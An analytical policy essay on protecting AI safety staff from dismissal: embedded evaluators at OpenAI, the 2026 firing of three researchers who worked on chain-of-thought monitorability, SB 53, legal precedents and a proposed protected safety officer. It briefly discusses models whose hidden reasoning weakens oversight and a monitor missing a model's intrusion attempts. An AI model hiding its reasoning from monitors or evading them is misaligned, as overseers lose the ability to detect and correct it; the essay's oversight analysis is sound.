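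Even if the conversation takes place, Apollo cannot publish what the engineer told it unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently, according to the terms quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can report that it declined and how this limits the conclusions. The rule has some merit, because an employee can be mistaken and it would be unfair to publish a rumour as a finding. The engineer's tip could also lead Apollo to the monitoring records, which would be better evidence than her word. But OpenAI could have addressed the concern about rumours by asking Apollo to check what staff said before publishing it, without requiring notice of who wanted to talk.

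OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects the relationships to deepen. An evaluator could carry a developer's secrets to a rival. METR's own security is also imperfect. It disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen a key to public AI models and later probed its systems, though it believed they had reached nothing sensitive. These are good reasons to keep model designs from visiting evaluators, but weaker reasons to control which employees they may talk to informally.

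Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. An assessor with that access might have found a dispute about monitoring without anyone reporting it. According to thezvi, none of the four engagements checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, which is what an overruled employee would most want an outsider to check. He still thinks the four are good choices doing useful work, which seems fair. They will study the models and may find dangers that no employee has noticed, but hearing complaints about executives isn't part of their role.

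Money and future access also affect how far an employee can rely on an assessor. Anthropic's first named embedded evaluator was the consultancy Accenture, which it will pay directly. The two companies already run a joint business group, and Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that a group of evaluators has argued against such commercial ties. METR is in a better financial position, having raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, but developers still decide whether to invite it back. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* says that METR tried not to invite comparisons between companies, and that later assessments needed clearer standards for what assessors and the public should see.

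Employees who talk to assessors without permission also take a legal risk, because SB 53 does not list assessors among the people a covered employee can safely tell about a danger. Tomek Korbak, one of the three researchers OpenAI fired that autumn, wants companies to write clear rules for such contact, according to Hindustan Times.

A workable rule could let any employee speak privately to an embedded assessor about safety, without notice to management, on anything except a specified list of secrets such as model architecture and weights. METR asked for private staff interviews in October. A legislature could back the rule by adding accredited assessors to SB 53's list of recipients for protected disclosures. Companies would have to accept some risk of leaks, and assessors would spend part of their time on office grievances unrelated to safety.

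Assessors would also need to see what executives did with the warnings they received. The closest plan to this is a second assessment, which Transluce and OpenAI intend to hold over about eight weeks in early 2027. Unlike the first, it should include information on how test results affect decisions to release a model.

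## Protection from dismissal

An escalation route is of little use to an employee who expects to lose her job for using it. Even her willingness to talk privately with an embedded assessor depends on what she thinks her employer would do if it found out.

### How the risk of dismissal changes advice

Most American employees work at will, so their employer can dismiss them at any time without giving a reason. The law forbids some reasons, such as retaliation for certain reports to the government. But an employee who suspects a forbidden reason usually has to sue to find out the real reason.

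AI developers also pay many staff partly in shares that vest, or become theirs, over several years. Suppose an evaluator's $4 million in shares vests in equal monthly parts over four years. If the company dismisses her after 15 months, she loses the remaining $2.75 million. At that point she is writing up a worrying test and thinks the bluntest accurate wording carries a 5% risk of dismissal. Using it would cost her $137,500 on average and bring her no personal gain. If she writes "merits further study" instead, the risk of dismissal has softened her report, even if the company has never dismissed anyone over a test result.

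OpenAI's 2024 promise not to cancel vested shares would not protect a dismissed employee's unvested shares. Foreign researchers who are dismissed can also lose their right to stay in the country. People on the H-1B, a common American visa for skilled workers, generally have up to 60 days after losing a job to find another sponsor, change their status or leave.

Dismissal is less of a risk for well-known researchers, since a competitor will probably hire them. Some companies also let staff criticise them openly. On 11 September 2026, Tomek Korbak wrote on X that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and very happy that he could say so, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info*. OpenAI fired him about three weeks later and says his opinions had nothing to do with it. That may be true, but his colleagues cannot check,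 and they have no formal protection to rely on if they doubt it.

### The three researchers' work

Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang worked on whether people can still monitor advanced models. Before it answers, a reasoning model writes out intermediate steps, called its chain of thought, which a person or another AI can read for signs of misbehaviour. In 2025, before joining OpenAI, Korbak and Balesni led a paper that called such monitoring a valuable but fragile opportunity. Its co-authors included Wang and senior people from several AI companies.

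At OpenAI, Korbak looked into why monitorability had dropped in models of Astra's class. Balesni, a founding member of Apollo Research, tested models for misaligned behaviour. Both worked on the Hugging Face investigation. Wang co-led the company's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a model is safe enough to use. She also coined the term "pacing" for slowing AI development so that safety research can keep up. Korbak and colleagues write that 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition supporting the idea.

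In the summer of 2026, Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for AI companies to avoid designs that hide more of a model's reasoning. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI Slack channel whose members included the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. By August, Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal. He told the Wall Street Journal that he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. He also said that OpenAI authorised him to speak to Greenblatt about it before he sent Greenblatt a version without company secrets.

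METR had meanwhile hired Greenblatt as a contractor to help read the logs of the Hugging Face attack. Korbak says he communicated with Greenblatt through OpenAI's Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. By their own accounts, both men had work reasons to talk to the person OpenAI came to suspect.

### The investigation and the dismissals

On 1 September, the news site The Information reported that Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. Pachocki called the report "confused". Within weeks, OpenAI told employees it was investigating the leak. Its security staff called in the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. According to Balesni, the investigators said they suspected Greenblatt of the leak and wanted to read the researchers' Signal messages to him. Some of the researchers had set these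 messages to disappear.

A week later, OpenAI summoned the three to simultaneous meetings at 2 p.m. and fired them. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* gives the date as 1 October. Korbak wrote that a security guard took his badge and walked him out of the building, according to The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026).

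Each reports a different explanation. Korbak says the company objected to how he had communicated with METR, without saying what he had done or when. Balesni says he heard that he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. Wang says the reason was that she had repeatedly opened an executive's e-mail. All three say they never received a written explanation of what sensitive information they had mishandled.

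OpenAI has publicly given broader grounds for the firings. On 1 October it said the three had mishandled sensitive information "outside established company procedures". *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company later described a pattern of misconduct and did not link the firings to METR or Hugging Face. OpenAI told NPR that the mishandling went beyond the researchers' work with an outside evaluation group, which suggests this work was at least part of the problem.

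### The letter and OpenAI's reply

On 8 October, the three published a letter to the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. They denied leaking to The Information and said the article had harmed their work on limits that all companies would accept. They wrote that Korbak had tried to follow OpenAI's policies while the company was still developing its policies for the investigation.

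According to the letter, Wang had been given access to the executive's inbox for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove that access, but the department failed to do so. The two inboxes appeared as one. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she told the executive within minutes. The letter also mentions a rumour about a shared board-level memo and says that OpenAI never raised this with them.

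They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside auditors, to preserve its ability to monitor its models, and to set clear rules for working with outside safety organisations, but they did not ask for their jobs back.

OpenAI's research leaders replied on 9 October that the investigation had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter", according to their statement as reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026). They did not describe the breach, because they generally keep employment matters private. They wrote that OpenAI forgives good-faith mistakes and does not fire people for raising concerns, and that they agreed with the letter about monitorability.

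On 29 October, twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives sent Sam Altman 11 sets of questions, with answers due by 13 November. According to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026), they asked what the three researchers had shared, with whom, and why this justified dismissal. OpenAI does not appear to have published a reply. When OpenAI announced its terms for embedded assessors in November, all three researchers called the terms a retreat from Altman's promise, thezvi reports.

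### What is agreed and what is disputed

Both sides agree that OpenAI fired the three after a leak investigation that included their phones. They also agree that Korbak used Signal to talk to an outside researcher and that Wang had access to an executive's inbox, but they disagree about most of the rest.

| Point | The researchers | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| The leak to The Information | They were not the source. Greenblatt denies leaking too. | It investigated them over a leak but has not publicly named them as the source. |
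| Contacts with outsiders | These were part of their jobs and revealed no confidential information. | They broke clear policies on sensitive information more than once. |
| Signal | Disappearing messages are normal security practice. | The company had not approved Signal, but its use was not the only ground. |
| Wang's e-mail access | She had asked IT to end it and opened the message by mistake. | The access itself was not the problem. |
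| The real reason | Korbak believes it was his warnings about monitoring. | It was a breach of trust that the company has not described. |

Wiblin argues in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that OpenAI's reasons for firing three employees looked like pretexts because they were weak and differed from person to person, even though it fired all three at the same moment. The timing is poor evidence of pretext, because a company that suspects several people over one leak has a good reason to fire them all at once, before any of them can warn the others or delete anything. The reasons could also differ because the employees had done different things.

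OpenAI's vagueness counts more heavily against it. As thezvi concedes, a company can have legal, ethical and practical reasons not to explain a dismissal in public, and a full explanation might reveal the secret the company was protecting. But these are weak reasons for not telling Korbak which message broke which rule. If the three are right that nobody told them, they had no chance to correct a mistake.

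OpenAI could still be right about the breach, because a researcher can sincerely believe that he has removed every secret from a document and be wrong. Part of Balesni hopes that the firings were "just a badly executed investigation mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. A badly executed investigation would not be retaliation, but it could frighten the remaining staff just as much.

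### Whether SB 53 would cover them

The three probably count as covered employees under California's SB 53, because their jobs involved assessing or managing the risks the act describes. Their contacts with Greenblatt and METR fit the act's protections poorly, since neither is on its list of protected recipients. Nolan quotes Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, who knew of no law protecting disclosures to outside safety organisations and thought there probably should not be one.

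Korbak could reply that METR was helping OpenAI with an investigation and that talking to METR was his job. That is a good answer to the charge that he broke company rules, but it does not make METR a protected recipient.

The researchers' warnings inside the company are more likely to be protected. Korbak says he had raised concerns about monitoring for months, and Balesni took his proposal to a board member. But the act covers such warnings only if they point to a specific danger of catastrophe or a breach of the act. An argument that the industry should avoid models with hidden reasoning may be too general. A report that the monitor for a particular model had missed attempts to break into other systems would have a much stronger claim to protection. Outsiders cannot tell which kind of warning the researchers sent without seeing the messages.

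The California Attorney General's lawsuit of November 2026 is unlikely to settle this, because the complaint does not rely on the rules against retaliation.

### Why mixed motives are hard to prove

An employer can have two reasons for a dismissal, one lawful and one not. A manager who is tired of a researcher's warnings may wait until the researcher breaks a rule and then dismiss them for it. The researcher did break the rule, but a colleague who had raised no concerns might only have been reprimanded.

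Once an employee shows that a protected report contributed to the dismissal, SB 53 puts the burden of proof on the company. But most of the evidence about the company's motives is in its own files.

Comparing the dismissed employees with their colleagues helps less than one might expect. Suppose 30 employees at a developer have messaged outsiders on an unapproved app, and six of them are known for criticising the company. The company fires three of the 30, all of them critics. If it had picked the three at random, the chance that all would be critics is about 1 in 200.

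Critics who want more outside scrutiny also talk to outsiders more, so this evidence may be weaker than it looks. They may have sent 80% of the messages, including the worst ones. An honest investigation and a purge could therefore single out the same people. To tell the two apart, a court would have to compare employees who did nearly the same thing, and there may be only two or three of them.

OpenAI questioned other employees besides the three. If one of those others had used Signal in the same way but kept quiet about safety and kept their job, that would be important evidence against the company. Messages that have disappeared make this comparison harder, because neither the researchers nor OpenAI can show whether the messages were harmless.

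### Gebru and Aschenbrenner

Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's Ethical AI team, left the company in December 2020 after a dispute about a paper on the risks of large language models. Google told her to withdraw the paper or remove its employees' names from it. She asked who had reviewed the paper and what they had said, and wrote that she would agree on a leaving date if Google did not meet her conditions. She also told an internal group by e-mail that its work on diversity was achieving nothing.

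Google said that it was accepting Gebru's resignation immediately, partly because parts of an e-mail she had sent were "inconsistent with the expectations of a Google manager". Gebru says she had not resigned and that Google fired her. Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, said that she had submitted her paper for review a day before its deadline, when the company needed two weeks, and that the paper ignored relevant research. Many colleagues replied that Google had rarely enforced the two-week rule. If so, Google may have applied it selectively.

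Google fired Margaret Mitchell, Gebru's co-lead, in February 2021, saying she had moved confidential documents and other employees' private data out of the company. She had reportedly used a script to search her emails for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru, and that search gave Google a new ground for dismissing her.

Leopold Aschenbrenner's case at OpenAI is closer to the events of 2026. He worked on the Superalignment team until the company fired him in April 2024 over an alleged leak. He says he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers for comment. He had also written a memo criticising OpenAI's security, which he sent to board members after a serious security incident. thezvi's *OpenAI #8* summarises his account, in which the company reprimanded him for sending it and later told him it would not have fired him without the memo.

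OpenAI told *The New York Times* in July 2024 that the concerns he had raised did not lead to his dismissal, and it disputed his description of its security. He says the company stated its motive openly. Such a statement is rare and would be strong evidence in court, but his account is the only public evidence of that conversation.

### Company lawyers who lost their jobs

Lawyers have more professional duties than safety researchers, but some courts have given them less protection from dismissal. Roger Balla was the in-house lawyer for Gambro, an Illinois company that distributed kidney dialysis equipment. In 1985 its German affiliate offered it machines that might not clean patients' blood properly. Balla told the company's president to reject them because they did not meet federal rules. The president rejected them, but later planned to sell them to a customer who bought "only on price".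 When Balla found out, he said he would do whatever was necessary to stop the sale, and Gambro fired him. The next day he reported the shipment to the federal regulator, which seized it.

In *Balla v. Gambro* (1991), the Illinois Supreme Court held that Balla, an in-house lawyer, could not sue for retaliatory discharge, although an ordinary employee in his position probably could have. The court gave three main reasons. Illinois's professional rules already required lawyers to reveal information when necessary to prevent death or serious injury, so protecting the public did not require letting him sue. Companies might tell their lawyers less if those lawyers could sue them. And it would be unfair to make a client pay damages because its lawyer obeyed his profession's rules.

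Justice Charles Freeman dissented, arguing that the majority ignored how people behave when their livelihood is at stake. A lawyer who knows that he will lose his job for being honest, and that he can't recover any of the loss, may ignore wrongdoing, whatever the rules require. Freeman thought the courts should give lawyers reasons to do their duty beyond the satisfaction of having done it.

Freeman has the better argument. A legal duty does not guarantee compliance, which is why tax inspectors audit people even though the law already obliges everyone to pay. The majority's worry about candour is more serious, but it fits this case poorly, because Gambro's president had already kept the sale from his lawyer without any lawsuit to fear. The majority's main reason, that lawyers already have a duty to report, is also weaker in states where the rules only permit them to warn outsiders, since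 a lawyer who may lawfully stay silent has even less reason to accept dismissal.

California took a different view in *General Dynamics v. Superior Court* (1994). Andrew Rose, an in-house lawyer, said the company had fired him partly for advising that its pay policy might be illegal. The California Supreme Court reasoned that a lawyer with only one client is under more pressure than an outside lawyer and so needs more protection. Under the ruling, an in-house lawyer can sue if the company fired him for doing something his professional duties required or for refusing to do something they forbade. He can also sue where a non-lawyer could, but only if a statute or professional rule lets him reveal the facts.

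The lawyer must also be able to prove the case without breaking the client's confidence. Judges can seal documents and limit who sees them, but if that isn't enough, they must dismiss the claim. An AI developer's lawyer who was fired for refusing to help with an illegal release would probably have a claim, but one fired for urging a delay to a lawful but dangerous release probably would not.

Sanford Wadler's case shows that such a claim can succeed. He had been general counsel of Bio-Rad Laboratories, a California maker of medical and research equipment, for more than 20 years. In early 2013 he told the audit committee that he suspected bribery in the company's Chinese business. Outside lawyers investigated and found no improper payments. Bio-Rad fired him that June and said he had performed badly and behaved erratically.

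At the trial, Wadler's side presented a negative performance review by the chief executive, dated two months before the dismissal. The file's metadata showed that the chief executive had created it the month after the dismissal. The judge let Wadler use confidential information he needed for his case, and in 2017 the jury found for him. A federal law doubled part of his award, bringing the total to about $10.9 million.

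In 2019, the appeals court in *Wadler v. Bio-Rad* removed the doubling because the US Supreme Court had since ruled that the federal law that allowed it protects only people who have reported to the SEC. It also set aside the verdict under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act because the trial judge had given the jury a wrong instruction. But it upheld the claim under California law, with $2.96 million in compensation and $5 million in punitive damages, which left Wadler with about $8 million six years after he lost his job. Wadler had unusually good evidence because metadata showed that the review was backdated. A more careful employer could have given the same excuse without leaving that evidence.

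### The EU's data protection officer

European law gives one kind of internal adviser, the data protection officer, more job security than American law gives these lawyers. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), public authorities and companies that monitor people or handle sensitive data on a large scale must appoint one. The officer advises the organisation, checks whether it follows data protection law, and deals with the regulator.

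Article 38 of the GDPR protects an organisation's data protection officer. The organisation must involve the officer in good time in every issue about personal data, and provide the necessary resources and access. It may not tell the officer how to carry out the role, or dismiss or penalise the officer for performing it. The officer reports directly to the highest level of management. European regulators read "penalise" broadly, to include a delayed promotion or even a threat. A similar rule for AI developers would give an evaluator who feared losing her shares a legal protection to cite.

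The GDPR protects the officer's judgement, but management can reject the officer's advice, and the organisation remains responsible for the decision. An organisation that breaks these rules risks a fine of up to €10 million or 2% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For a large AI developer, this maximum is far higher than the $1 million maximum under SB 53.

In *Leistritz* (2022), a German company had dismissed its data protection officer, who also led its legal team, because it was moving both jobs to outside providers. The GDPR did not forbid the dismissal, because the company was not punishing her for her work. But German law allows an employer to dismiss such an officer only for a serious cause, and this reorganisation was not one. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that countries may add such protection, as long as companies can still remove an officer who lacks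 the necessary professional qualities or does not do the job properly.

In *X-FAB Dresden* (2023), a company had removed its data protection officer because he also chaired its works council, the body that represents employees, and it saw a conflict of interest between the two roles. The court ruled that a data protection officer may hold another role, but not one in which he decides why and how the organisation processes personal data. Germany's Federal Labour Court then upheld his removal. By the same logic, a protected safety officer should not also decide what a model is for or how the company trains it.

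Practice falls short of the legal text. In January 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the national regulators, reported the results of a large survey of data protection officers and their organisations. Many officers lacked time, money or training, and some had no regular access to top management. Protection from dismissal does not help much if an officer has too many other duties to do the job properly.

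A second model is Article 41 of the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires the largest online platforms and search engines to have a compliance function independent of their operations, with enough authority and resources, and access to the management body. The head of compliance must be an independent senior manager who reports directly to that body and can warn it about risks. The company must give the head's name to the regulators and cannot remove the head without the management body's prior approval.

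Article 41 of the Digital Services Act gives weaker protection than the GDPR because it doesn't ban dismissing the head of compliance for doing the job and only requires the management body to approve the dismissal. That approval means little if the management body consists of the executives whom the head has annoyed. The Act's subject matter is more relevant to AI developers, though, because the compliance function must check that the platform identifies systemic risks and takes reasonable measures against them, which is close to what a developer's safety team does.

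### A protected AI safety officer

A protected safety officer at an AI developer would need features from both laws:

- a statute that creates the post and lists its tasks, so that a court can tell what "performing them" means;
- a fixed term of perhaps five years, with pay in cash or in shares that dismissal cannot cancel;
- freedom from instructions about what to test or conclude, and from any duty to build or launch models;
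- the right to meet the board's safety committee without executives present;
- removal only by that committee, for a serious cause that it explains in writing to the officer and a regulator.

The officer would not need a veto, because a committee with the power to halt releases could act on the officer's advice. A company might also be more willing to protect the officer from dismissal if the officer could not block a product.

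The GDPR protects only the data protection officer, not the officer's staff, and it would be a mistake to copy this limit. Korbak, Balesni and Wang were not heads of safety. If OpenAI had had a protected safety officer, it could still have fired them and left the officer with nobody who understood the logs. The company should therefore have to give the officer and the committee written reasons before it dismisses anyone on the safety staff. It could still dismiss people, but a manager with a weak reason would have to put it in writing for someone outside the reporting line.

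A developer could adopt most of these protections by contract, without waiting for a law. Senior executives often negotiate contracts that give them extra pay and early vesting of their shares if the company dismisses them without good cause. A company could offer its head of safety the same terms. The head of safety would still have to sue to enforce them, and a regulator would not know about the dismissal.

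### Poor performers

One objection is that protection would shelter people who are bad at their jobs. An officer might miss obvious dangers, or warn about everything until nobody listens, and still be in the post four years later. The law in *Leistritz* partly addresses this objection. It bans dismissing an officer for performing the task, but an employer must remain able to remove one who can't or won't do the work.

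It can be hard to tell whether an officer was dismissed for poor performance or for reporting a concern. Bio-Rad, for example, said that Wadler had performed badly. A safety committee could reduce the problem by reviewing the officer's work itself every year, against criteria set in advance. If the company then claimed, soon after an unwelcome report, that the officer had been incompetent for years, any favorable reviews from those years would be evidence against the claim.

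Some mediocre officers would still serve out their terms, but this problem is limited to one post per company and a fixed number of years. It would be much larger if the same rules covered every safety researcher, which is a good reason to give the rest of the staff only the weaker protection of written reasons for dismissal.

### Security investigations

The other objection is more serious for AI developers, because they do have to worry about spies and thieves. If a developer could not investigate its safety staff, spies would have a reason to seek safety jobs. On 13 October 2026, the US Justice Department announced charges against an OpenAI engineer, Abdulrahman Alfozan, for hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years* adds that, according to a court filing, he was in regular contact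 with a Saudi royal who was trying to recruit him.

An employer can protect its secrets without immediately dismissing an employee it suspects. It could suspend the employee's access within minutes while continuing to pay their salary and vest their shares. An outside investigator cleared to see the secret material would then have 30 days to examine the evidence and hear the employee's answer. The company could dismiss the employee only after this review. If it had strong evidence of theft, it could still call the police at once.

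A safety researcher's personal phone may contain a protected report to the attorney general, or messages from a colleague who is thinking of making one. An employer that searches the phone for evidence of a suspected leak could also learn who its whistleblowers are. The outside investigator should therefore do the search, look only for material relevant to the leak, and keep the rest from the company.

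This procedure would be slower, some leakers would receive a month's pay they did not deserve, and the outside investigator would be one more person who knows the secret. But in a case like OpenAI's, the company could have kept its designs private while an independent investigator checked whether a breach had occurred. It would also have had to tell each researcher what it suspected them of while they could still respond.
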